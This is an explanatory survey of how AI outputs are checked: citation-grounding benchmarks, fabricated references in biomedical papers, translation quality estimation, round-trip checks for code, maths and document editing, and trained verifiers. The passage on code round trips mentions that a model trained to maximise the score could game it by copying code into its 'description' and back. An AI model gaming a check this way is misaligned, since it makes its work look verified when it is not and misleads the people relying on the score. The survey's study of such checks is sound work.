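*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested reference and content grounding together. It has 950 questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model added two follow-up questions to each, and the model under test had to cite sources for its factual claims.

The judge was a program built around GPT-5-mini. It split each answer into single claims, searched the web for each claim in up to five rounds, and downloaded the full text of promising sources, including PDFs. It then selected about 1,500 words of relevant text and decided whether the source existed and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looked for invented packages and functions instead.

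The earlier comparison of small and large Claude models came from this benchmark, and the GPT-5 family shows the same pattern. The average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. The newer GPT-5.2 with reasoning had a rate of 53.8%, or 38.2% with web search. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate, 30.2%. All of these models now have successors.

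For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures if we assume that the lookup catches every bad reference and raises no false alarms.

| Model | Hallucinated claims | Reference failures | Content failures | Hallucinations a perfect lookup would catch | Hallucinations among the claims that pass |
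|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% | 38.6% | 83.9% | 46% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3% | 28.1% | 73.8% | 37% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% | 12% | 49% |

Web search improved the answers but made the lookup less useful. For Opus 4.5, the detection rate *r* of a perfect lookup fell from 46% to 24%, because most of the remaining errors cited a real source that didn't support the claim. If a reader confirmed that every reference existed, a quarter of the claims they accepted would still be hallucinated, or half for GPT-5.2.

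Fan and colleagues think this happens because paper titles appear all over the web, while a paper's details usually appear only in its full text. The models also couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, so better tools might remove some of these errors.

The effect of search varied by field. It cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 85% to 29% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% in law. In programming, the rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search.

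The judge also makes mistakes. On content grounding, it agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. If every disagreement had been a false alarm, the true content failure rate for Opus 4.5 with search would be closer to 18% than 30%, but content failures would still be much more common than reference failures. The rates also cover only cited claims, so a model could make uncited claims without affecting its score.

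*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for questions about PDF files, does not use a catalogue because the user already has the source. It contains 1,897 questions about 711 documents averaging 40.6 pages. A model must answer each question and draw a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer. To identify the essential evidence, the researchers hid each element in turn from a strong model and noted when it could no longer answer. Their strict score gives credit only if both the answer and the cited region are right.

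| Model | Answer quality | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus have almost the same answer scores but very different strict scores, which also require the citation to be right. From one Gemini generation to the next, the answer score rose by only 4 points and the strict score by 29. Better answers therefore don't automatically bring better citations, though Google has clearly improved Gemini's.

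The two columns aren't quite in the same units, because answer quality is a judge's score from 0 to 5, rescaled to 100. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), a later paper that uses part of the benchmark, has a more direct measure, the share of correct answers that fail to cite appropriate evidence. If we treat GPT-5.4's 87.1 as the percentage of its answers that are correct, about a third of those correct answers fail to cite appropriate evidence.

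These wrong citations harm users differently from the errors in HalluHard. A user who rejects every answer whose cited passage doesn't support it would throw out about a third of GPT-5.4's right answers. More wrong answers wouldn't necessarily pass the check, but the false alarm rate *f* would be so high that many users would stop checking.

The strict score may understate how useful the citations are to a reader. According to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong*, Qwen3-VL-235B found the right page in just under 58% of cases but had a strict score of only 22.5. A reader sent to the right page could often find the passage without a well-placed box.

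Language models have long cited sources that don't fully support their answers. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) reports on 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, a small open model that received three passages with each question and had to cite them. The cited evidence fully supported only 44.4% of the answers, partly supported 24.8%, and contradicted 10.7%. Partial support was the most common fault and is the hardest to judge, because a reader has to decide how much of a claim the source needs to cover.

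### Why invented references increased in print

The retest of older findings showed that the newest models rarely invent references, yet published papers contain more and more invented ones. Maxim Topaz and his colleagues audited 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers for *The Lancet*. As reported in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, they flagged 4,046 references as fabricated because the titles appeared in none of four databases. The rate was about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023. It started climbing in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

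Zhao and colleagues estimate a far higher number, 146,932 invented references during 2025 in their four archives. Both audits cover PubMed Central, where Topaz's figure for the end of 2025 works out at roughly 0.013% of references, about a twentieth of the 0.27% that Zhao and colleagues estimate for August. Topaz's team flagged references one by one, while Zhao and colleagues measured a rise in unmatched references, which would include references that couldn't be matched for any other new reason. It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth, but both studies found a steep rise from the middle of 2024.

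Topaz's team attributes the delay after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 to publishing time, since a paper usually appears 100 to 200 days after submission. That can't fully explain it, because the steepest rise on the preprint servers also began in mid-2024, and journals don't delay preprints. Zhao and colleagues suggest that by then chatbots had gained web search and research assistants that generate citations automatically.

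Wider use can outweigh a falling invention rate, and what reaches print also depends on how many invented references somebody removes. Let *u* be the share of references that authors take from a model, *h* the share of those that the model invents, and *m* the share of invented ones that nobody removes. Then

$$\text{invented share of published references} = u \times h \times m$$

Suppose *u* rises from 1% to 10%, *h* falls from 20% to 5%, and *m* stays at 80%. The published share rises from 0.16% to 0.40%, even though the fraction of supplied references that the models invent falls by three quarters.

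There is decent evidence that *u* has risen. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same pattern among individual papers. This is only a correlation, and the *Lancet* team doesn't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers.

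*h* depends on which models authors used, and many of those models were older. In one experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o produced 176 references for literature reviews. Nearly 20% were fabricated, and 45% of the real ones contained errors. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August 2025 and Topaz's in February 2026, so neither audit can show whether models released later in 2026 invent fewer references.

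The evidence on *m* is the most worrying, because a lookup would catch many of these references. The rise came mostly from papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched, as you would expect if authors accept a model's suggestions without checking each one. The authors concerned were also less experienced, having published 62.1% fewer earlier papers on arXiv than comparable authors.

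Zhao and colleagues found that moderators and reviewers missed most non-existent references. They estimate that 78.8% passed arXiv's moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived. But Grounded AI's chief executive told *Nature* that his company's tool flags about ten times as many suspicious references in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch most of them.

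He sells the tool, but the two findings are compatible because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals went on to publish. Editors may reject many papers with invented references and still rarely remove those references from the papers they accept. At the time of Topaz's audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers they had published.

Unchecked references also damage the catalogues. When a published paper cites a non-existent work, Google Scholar can give that work its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their procedure accepts a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title. An invented title that enough authors copy would therefore pass, and the detection rate would fall even if the models and the checking program stayed the same.

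### What carries over to other tasks

The catalogue lookup carries over only to tasks that have a catalogue. Court judgments have databases and software packages have registries, but Zhao and colleagues point out that there is no equivalent for factual claims in a policy memo or a clinical note. They consider science close to the best case for this check.

Even where there is a record to check against, a check may need to be redesigned. Fan and colleagues couldn't use their claim-by-claim method on programming answers because code often calls a function defined in the same answer. A web search for that function finds nothing, so the check would reject correct code. They instead had the judge assess each answer as a whole, so their programming rates count bad answers rather than bad claims.

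The support test carries over to more tasks. It compares a claim with a text, so it also suits summaries, answers about a user's files, and contract reviews. The test is still needed when the model has the text. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that on Google's FACTS benchmark, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1% when answering from a supplied document. From memory, they scored 55.8% and 30.6%. The questions differ, so the size of the improvement means little, but both models still failed about a third of the tasks for which they had the document.

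Researchers have worked on automating the support test for several years. FActScore, from 2023, checks long answers claim by claim. In SAFE, from 2024, a model writes a Google query for each claim, reads the short extracts Google returns, and repeats this five times before deciding whether the results support the claim. Fan and colleagues say this works well for easy facts covered by encyclopedias. It is less suited to a claim that depends on a footnote or a table deep inside a paper, because the extract may leave out the decisive sentence. Their own judge reads the full text and stops searching once it has enough evidence.

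They compared the methods on about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions:

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One human annotator with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the humans | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the humans | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the humans | 94.0% | 81.8% |

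All three automatic methods are about as good as people at confirming that a source exists, but worse at judging whether it supports the claim. Reading the full text seems to help, though the difference between HalluHard's judge and SAFE is about seven claims out of 120. The annotators needed around ten hours for this small sample because they first had to understand the papers, which explains why there are so few human judgments to compare the checkers with.

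When GPT-5-mini answered the research questions itself, without search, 92.6% of its claims were hallucinated. When it acted as a judge, with the source text provided and reasoning switched on, its verdicts matched people's on almost nine claims out of ten. A weak model can evidently check much stronger ones if the source supplies the knowledge it lacks. This fits the trained-checker view fairly well, but the skill carries over only where somebody can supply the source.

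Agreement on ten research answers doesn't show that the judge reads statutes or clinical guidelines equally well. Showing transfer would require one checker's detection and false alarm rates in each field, and general figures for factual accuracy can't replace those. Fan and colleagues note that hallucination rates for the GPT-5 family fell to around 1% on LongFact, a benchmark of well-documented topics, even without web access. On HalluHard's research questions, which also demand citations, GPT-5's rate was 91.1%.

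CiteVQA offers some indirect evidence, since any support test involves finding the passage that supports an answer. This skill carried over, but with a clear loss. The Decoder reports that the best system's strict score was 85.0 on academic and technical documents but 63.3 on newspapers and magazines, which have busier layouts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall of the essential evidence also dropped, from about 69% with a single document to 55% when the answer drew on several.

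Some of that loss comes from searching rather than judging. When Ma and colleagues gave models only the relevant pages or the right document, scores rose, by over 13 points for the small Qwen3-VL-8B. A support test is therefore likely to carry over best when a person or program has already narrowed the text, as with a two-page contract, and worst when the test also requires finding one sentence in a large archive.

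### Claims with no source to consult

A claim can pass both tests and still be false, because the support test only measures agreement with a source, and the source may be wrong. Agreement is what a user wants from a summary, but a patient asking about a treatment needs to know whether it works.

Other statements have no source. Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether a client should settle a case. A lookup can confirm that the cited judgments exist, and a support test can confirm that they state the rules the model attributes to them. But whether to settle also depends on the strength of the witnesses, the cost of a trial and how much risk the client will accept, and no document contains the answer. Similarly, one guideline may recommend a drug for a patient's heart and another may recommend a drug for the same patient's kidneys, but neither may cover what to do when the two drugs interact.

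HalluHard leaves such errors out by design. Fan and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated only if it lacks grounding, and they treat faulty reasoning as a separate kind of failure. A model could therefore get a perfect score even if its conclusion doesn't follow from its well-sourced facts.

A checker that requires a supporting passage for every sentence can also reject good work. A new proof, an original reading of a poem or a sensible piece of advice may go beyond everything its author cites. The checker would flag these along with fabricated claims, and its false alarm rate would be highest for the most original parts of the text.

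## Translation checks and their use on other tasks

A sentence can have many good translations, and a program can't check a new one by looking it up. Developers instead use two checks that need only the original text and the translation. Quality estimation scores the translation, and the round-trip check translates it back and compares the result with the original.

### Scoring a translation without a reference

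Quality-estimation models mostly learn from human ratings of translations. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), describes several. CometKiwi, one of the best in 2022, began as a general multilingual model, which its developers trained on such ratings to predict a rating from a source sentence and its translation. MetricX-25 is a newer trained system, built on Google's open model Gemma 3. GEMBA-v2 skips this training and prompts a general model, GPT-4.1 mini, to judge the translation.

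Raters score translations on scales such as one where 0% means "broken", 33% "flawed", 66% "good" and 100% "perfect". Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* ("we don't speak Italian"), which a system has translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" A rater might give that 25%. The English is fluent, so a checker can only notice the errors by comparing it with the Italian.

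Since these models learn from ratings of particular texts, they may do worse on others. In 2022 the organisers of a metrics competition at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, called trained metrics robust to different domains. In *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024) suspected that the competition made the metrics look more robust than they were. Most of the training ratings came from earlier WMT competitions, which often used the same kinds of text, such as news, from year to year.

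To find out, they had linguists with medical experience make about 25,000 judgements of biomedical translations in 11 language directions. They then measured how much better each metric agreed with people than simple metrics such as BLEU, which involve no training and count the words or characters a translation shares with a human one. They used this lead rather than raw agreement because one of the two sets might be harder to rank. The lead of the trained metrics shrank substantially on biomedical text, and some fell behind the simple metrics. BERTScore, which compares word meanings using a pretrained model but isn't trained on human ratings, kept its lead.

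The study measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs of translations that the metric and the human rater put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{same order} - \text{opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

COMET, a trained metric that also uses a human translation, had a τ of 0.287 on the biomedical text. Adding 1,000 biomedical ratings to its training raised this to 0.313, and adding 6,000 raised it to 0.328. The share of pairs it put in the same order as human raters rose from about 64% to about 66%, with most of the gain coming from the first 1,000 ratings. COMET was still the best metric on biomedical text in absolute terms, so this check did carry over to medicine, but its advantage over other metrics was much smaller, and only one new field was tested.

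### Judging systems and judging sentences

The 2025 WMT competition was a harder test. Its 16 language pairs included English into Bhojpuri and Maasai, which both have little text for models to learn from. The organisers picked source texts that a program predicted would be difficult to translate. Human raters scored only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, so the results describe performance on difficult text rather than on routine writing such as emails.

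Automatic raters built on large language models did best at deciding which translation system was better overall. They did worse at scoring segments (short stretches of text), where three simple baselines, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, took the top places, ahead of trained metrics that had done well in recent years. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and say it needs further analysis. They group fine-tuned and prompted language models together, so the overall ranking result doesn't show which approach is better.

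A rater can be good at comparing translation systems but poor at judging single sentences, because averaging removes a lot of noise. Suppose one system translates every one of 201 sentences better than another, and a rater recognises the better translation only 60% of the time, with independent mistakes. The rater will still prefer the better system overall more than 99% of the time. But for someone who has just one translated sentence, perhaps a warning on a medicine label, the rater's judgment is right only 60% of the time.

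The three winning baselines can't help that person either, because each compares the machine's translation with a human one, and anyone who already has a professional translation of the label doesn't need the machine's. The competition's best method for single segments isn't a check, because it requires a correct translation to begin with.

Research teams also submitted examples designed to expose weaknesses in automatic raters. These showed that the raters still agree poorly with people on languages with little available text, and can give good scores to fluent text unrelated to the source. The raters also had trouble marking exactly which words were wrong, and their accuracy varied a lot between languages. Newer results may change some of this. In January, *Pearmut* (2026), a paper on human evaluation of translation, listed the main findings of the 2026 competition as still to appear.

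A translation system can also use quality estimation during translation, producing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that do this. The chosen candidate may be a better translation, or its mistakes may be ones that automatic metrics overlook. The official ranking uses human judges for this reason.

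### How a wrong translation survives the return trip

The round-trip check needs no ratings, but a single idiom can make it fail in two ways. Suppose the original sentence is "The old farmer kicked the bucket", meaning that he died.

| French translation | What a French reader understands | Translation back into English | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Le vieux fermier a donné un coup de pied dans le seau* | He struck a pail with his foot | The old farmer kicked the bucket | Yes |
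| *Le vieux fermier a cassé sa pipe* | He died | The old farmer died | No |

The check accepts the wrong translation and rejects the right one, even though the system translated both back into English correctly. A looser comparison could accept the right translation, but no comparison of the English sentences could catch the wrong one, because its back-translation is identical to the original sentence.

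Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, explain when a round trip is informative. The task must have an inverse, an instruction that would take a perfect system back to the starting point. Errors from the outward step must also remain after the return step. For this to happen, the return step must produce different outputs for different inputs, which it fails to do in the farmer's case if both French sentences come back as "kicked the bucket". It must also not make an error that cancels the first one.

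Opposite errors happen when a system is wrong about the meaning of a word. French *éventuellement* means "possibly" but looks like "eventually". A system that treats it as "eventually" will translate "She will eventually recover" into French that means she might recover, then turn *éventuellement* back into "eventually". The patient's family would read something different from what the doctor wrote, yet the back-translation would match the original perfectly.

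Laban and colleagues consider such cancellation negligible because language models are partly random and don't make errors that systematically cancel out. That is convincing for slips, such as dropping a line from a table, since the model would have to invent the same line on the way back. It is less convincing for misconceptions, because the model has the same misconception in both directions. Using a model from another family might help here, as it did with other kinds of verification.

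### Reasoning models and translation

In December 2024 Narayanan and colleagues argued that extra computation when answering would do little for translation, especially where a model had never learned the language's idioms. *DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) later tested several models on 756 translation directions between 28 languages, with 50 sentences for each. One was a translation model, tested before and after training with DuPO, the paper's method of rewarding a model for passing round-trip checks. The paper scored the translations with COMET, here on a scale to 100, and with two other metrics.

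| Model | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.7 | 84.8 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking | 26.2 | 87.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 30.2 | 89.2 |
| Seed-X-7B-Instruct, a translation model | 28.8 | 87.0 |
| Seed-X-7B-Instruct after further training with DuPO | 30.3 | 89.1 |

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, translates very well, so the 2024 argument doesn't mean that reasoning models are poor translators. But a much smaller model trained specifically for translation matches it. The table also doesn't show what the reasoning contributed, because R1 differs from the other models in size and training data. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require running the same model with short and long reasoning on the same sentences.

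Human ratings on a separate set of difficult texts also suggest that extended reasoning doesn't make a large difference to translation. Experts scored translations from English or Chinese on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning, and an earlier version of R1 both averaged between 3.6 and 3.7. This only weakly supports the 2024 forecast, since the two models come from different companies.

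Neither test covers the strongest part of the forecast. She and colleagues chose languages that their translation model already supported, but Narayanan and colleagues had in mind languages with little available text. Longer reasoning might still help with other difficulties, such as spotting ambiguous sentences or keeping names consistent across a chapter.

Some translation systems, such as those Kocmi and colleagues describe, also use extra computation to produce many translations and choose one. Whether this helps depends on how good the quality-estimation model is, and that model is likely to be least reliable in the languages where translations most need improving.

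### Round trips in code and mathematics

Researchers have since used the round trip on tasks other than translation. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) applied it to programming two years before the work on document editing.

| Work | Forward task | Return task | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allamanis and colleagues | Describe a piece of code in words | Write the code from the description | The project's unit tests |
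| She and colleagues | Solve a mathematics problem | Recover a hidden number from the answer | Is it the same number? |
| Laban and colleagues | Edit a document | Undo the edit | A separate program for each type of document |

In the programming version, a model described a few lines of code in at most 128 characters. The researchers replaced those lines with the description as a comment and asked the same model to write code to match it. They did this three times for each piece of code, and the score was the share of attempts that passed the tests. On HumanEval and on ARCADE, a set of data-science problems, scores across seven models correlated at 0.96 with the models' ordinary success rates at writing code.

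That correlation shows that the method ranks models well, but not how well a round trip distinguishes correct from incorrect individual outputs. The WMT results show that the two can differ a lot. Round-trip scores were also much lower than ordinary scores. DeepSeekCoder-33B solved 75.6% of HumanEval problems from the original descriptions but completed only 40.2% of round trips. Its own descriptions left out details and lacked the worked examples in the originals.

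Sometimes the model can restore the code without a useful description, because the surrounding lines make the missing ones obvious. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeated the return step with an empty instruction ("TODO: Implement.") and subtracted the result:

$$\text{lift} = \text{success with the description} - \text{success without it}$$

For PaLM 2-S, an older Google model, the lift was −0.2 points, so its descriptions contributed nothing. DeepSeekCoder's lift was 30.4 points.

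The method needs no human-written problems, so the researchers could test 5,961 pieces of code from 58 real projects. Success varied widely between projects. It was highest in a collection of textbook algorithms and lowest in jedi, a tool for analysing Python programs, so even within programming a single benchmark was a poor guide to other work. A model could get a perfect score without describing the code, by copying it into the "description" and then copying it back. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely with ordinary models, but warn that it could arise naturally if someone trained a model to maximise the score.

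The check is also much harder to automate for a person who asks for a program, because they start from a description in words and would have to compare that request with the model's summary of its own code. The researchers started from working code because unit tests can compare two programs.

Mathematics lacks a full inverse. If a box holds 3 red and 5 blue balls, the total is 8, but nobody could reconstruct the question from the number 8. She and colleagues solve this by hiding one part of the question and leaving the rest visible. The return task becomes: a box holds 8 balls, 3 of them red and the rest blue, so how many are blue? If the model answers 5, the original answer of 8 earns a reward. In their notation, the question *x* has a known part $x_k$ and a hidden part $x_u$, and the return task *T* has to recover the hidden part from the known part and the answer *y*:

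$$T(y, x_k) = x_u$$

The hidden number must be recoverable from the correct answer. If 130 pupils are going on a school trip in buses that seat 50, the correct answer is three buses, but that would also be the answer for any number of pupils from 101 to 150. A reward based on recovering 130 would therefore penalize the correct answer. To avoid this, She and colleagues had a model select questions whose hidden number has only one recoverable value. Without this filter, average accuracy after training was 3.6 points lower for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5.4 points lower for a 4-billion-parameter model, though both still did better than before training.

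Training with the filter raised Qwen3-4B's average score on four sets of competition problems from 67.9% to 74.4%, and that of a stronger 7-billion-parameter model from 77.1% to 84.4%. In a separate experiment, training with these rewards brought a small base model to about 35%, nearly the same as training with the correct answers. This suggests that training doesn't need an answer key, at least for problems that have a usable return task.

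The same method can also choose among answers without any training. The model writes several solutions, tries the return question eight times for each, and keeps the solution whose answer leads back to the hidden number most often. Qwen3-4B's average on two years of AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 68.4% to 77.7%. Its score rose by 16.6 points on the 2024 contest but only 2.2 points on the 2025 contest. The smaller model's gain also came mostly from the 2024 contest. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

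A shared misconception can defeat this check as well. For example, if a shop raises a price of €100 by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, the final price is €96, but a model might treat the two changes as cancelling and answer €100. If the check hides the starting price, working back from €100 with the same mistake gives €100, so the wrong answer passes. The correct answer would fail, because the same mistake would give a starting price of €96.

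### Editing a document and undoing the edit

Laban and colleagues collected real documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounting, music notation and crystallography. For each document they wrote pairs of instructions, with the second reversing the first. In one pair, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them in date order. It carries out each instruction in a new session, so it can't refer back to the original. The model makes ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and errors accumulate because each trip starts from the result of the last.

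| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| o3 | 85.2 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

A perfect editor would score 100 throughout. On average, the best three models lost about a quarter of the content, and the full set of 19 lost about half. OpenAI's models improved very quickly, from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Reasoning on its own again brought no obvious benefit, since o3 did no better than GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length. Newer models now exist, so these scores probably no longer reflect the best available editor.

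Occasional large failures caused most of the loss, although the average scores suggest a slow decline. Round trips that lost at least ten points accounted for more than 80% of the total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such failure in 62% of its runs. A user who checked a few edits and found them perfect could easily conclude that the rest were fine.

Results also differed sharply between fields. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 edits. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met this standard, and it was the only field where most did. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. The task-bound view would predict the stronger results in Python, since developers can train models on code with automatic tests. But the same models improved in fields where such tests are not in common use, as the general-improvement view would predict.

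A high score shows that the content survived, but it doesn't prove that the edit was good. If a model converted a ledger into euros at the wrong exchange rate and converted it back at the same rate, every original amount would return. An edit is also easier to undo if the model does only part of it. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify a sample of more than 12,000 steps, and it labeled about one in six as carrying out only part of the instruction. The true results may therefore be somewhat worse than the scores suggest.

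Because each edit must be reversible, the check also excludes much ordinary editing, such as shortening a report or improving its style. Laban and colleagues could sometimes make an edit reversible by having the model keep a record. For instance, rearranging a document's sections destroys their original order, but the model can restore it if it has saved the order in a separate file. This does not work for a request such as "make this recipe more appealing", which has no single correct result to reverse.

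### What each new use had to rebuild

The comparison was as specific to its task as the inverse. In a recipe, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 should lower the score a lot, but changing 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms shouldn't affect it. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each of the 52 fields to extract the important content, then tested whether removing part of a document lowered its score proportionally.

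They also tried to replace these programs with a single general comparison. The best method used GPT-5.4 as a judge, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those of the specialised programs. The correlation fell to 0.47 among the harder cases, where the restored document was about as long as the original. The judge tended to rate damaged documents too highly because they still looked much like the originals, while methods that counted matching words or characters penalised harmless changes. The specialised programs were the standard for comparison, so any mistakes in them would also lower these correlations.

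Even within programming, Allamanis and colleagues had to change the comparison when they moved from writing code to editing it. They had no unit tests for the edits, so they required the restored edit to match the original exactly. Gemini Pro succeeded 12.9% of the time and the smaller Gemini Nano 2 succeeded 5.2% of the time. Their BLEU scores were nearly equal, at 73.7 and 72.3, because an edit leaves most of the code unchanged and even a model that did nothing would score well.

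Researchers can therefore reuse the round trip to design checks for other tasks, but each finished check works only on the task it was built for. A program that compares two recipes can't compare two ledgers, and the hidden-number method can't check a poem because there is no suitable number to hide. Checks may be getting easier to build, since Laban and colleagues used AI to help write their code and prepare the documents. But a person still had to decide that the recipe check should count the amount of butter and ignore the order of the ingredients.

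## Do verifiers trained on mathematics work in law, medicine and writing?

Laban and colleagues needed a separate comparison program for each of their 52 fields. A trained verifier could avoid that work because it can read a proof, a contract or a diagnosis without new code. Researchers have developed such verifiers mainly for mathematics, where answers are easy to confirm. If the trained-checker view is right, they should work in other subjects too.

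### How a verifier learns

A verifier is trained on a large set of labelled worked solutions. An outcome label records whether the final answer is right, and a step label records whether one step is right. Suppose a patient who weighs 70 kg needs 5 mg of a drug per kilogram per day, in two equal doses. A model writes that 5 × 70 is 300, then corrects this to 350 and gives the right dose, 175 mg. The outcome label is "right", but the first step label is "wrong", and developers usually assume that everything after a wrong step is wrong too. Outcome labels need only an answer key, while step labels require a person or another model to read the reasoning.

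A verifier can also give its verdict in two ways. A scorer returns a number between 0 and 1. If it scores each step, the lowest step score is usually used as the score for the whole solution. A reviewer writes an assessment and then answers yes or no, and its score is the probability it assigns to "yes". To train a reviewer, developers have a strong model write many assessments and keep those whose verdicts match the labels.

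People often use verifiers for best-of-N selection, in which a generator writes N answers and the verifier picks the one with the highest score. Suppose a model answers a tax question five times. It gives €420 three times and €380, the right answer, twice. A majority vote picks €420. If a verifier scores the wrong answers 0.55, 0.40 and 0.35 and the right ones 0.90 and 0.30, it picks €380, even though one right answer scored below every wrong one.

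How much a verifier helps depends on its detection rate *r*, the share of wrong answers it rejects, and its false alarm rate *f*, the share of right answers it rejects. Suppose a generator writes five answers, each with an independent 40% chance of being right, and the verifier has *r* = 80% and *f* = 10%. If the verifier picks at random among the answers it accepts, or among all five if it accepts none, its choice is right about 72% of the time. A perfect verifier would choose a right answer about 92% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the five is right.

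### Fourteen subjects instead of one

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared all four combinations of label and verdict under the same conditions in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. For mathematics, they used step labels written by people. For the wider test, they used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions in 14 subjects, including law and health, and took the step labels from a Llama model.

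| Verifier | Mathematics | 14 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome scorer | Weakest, and the small version did worse than a majority vote | About level with the step scorer |
| Step scorer | Better than the outcome scorer | About level with the outcome scorer |
| Outcome reviewer | Best by a small margin | Best |
| Step reviewer | Close second | Worst |

Someone choosing a verifier based on the mathematics results might have picked the step reviewer, which was the worst choice for the other subjects.

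This was partly because the solutions were longer. If a step verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, it accepts 90% of correct five-step solutions but only 55% of correct 30-step solutions. Step verifiers also did badly on solutions that recover from a mistake, like the one about the drug dose. Such solutions made up 15.3% of ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with human step labels. Larger step verifiers did worse on them than smaller ones, perhaps because they had learned more thoroughly to treat every step after a mistake as wrong.

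Another problem was that the step reviewer trained mostly on shorter solutions than it would later have to judge. A written assessment entered its training set only if it matched the labels at every step up to the first error, and assessments of long solutions seldom did. Filtering left 94,156 assessments for the step reviewer and 171,780 for the outcome reviewer.

The step labels outside mathematics came from a model and were probably less accurate than the human labels in mathematics. When Lee and colleagues deliberately corrupted some of those human labels, the step verifier got much worse. Step verifiers trained on labels from lawyers and doctors might therefore do better than the ones tested, but such labels are expensive.

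Lee and colleagues tested whether outcome verifiers succeed only by memorising which answers go with which questions. They kept the final step of each mathematics solution and replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The verifiers' performance fell sharply, so they were evidently using the reasoning as well.

The two scorers did much better when trained on all 14 subjects than when trained separately on each subject. The reviewers gained little, probably because they can draw more on what their language models already know, and some did better when trained on only one subject. Training on all the subjects also means training on many more examples, so the scorers' gains may have come partly from the amount of data rather than its variety.

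Lee and colleagues then tried the MMLU-Pro verifiers on MedQA, a medical exam, and LEXam, a set of law exams. The reviewers clearly beat the scorers on both. MMLU-Pro already covers law and health, so this shows only that a verifier can carry over to a new exam in a familiar subject. The outcome reviewer also takes more than 100 times as long per solution as a scorer.

### Verifiers that meet a new subject

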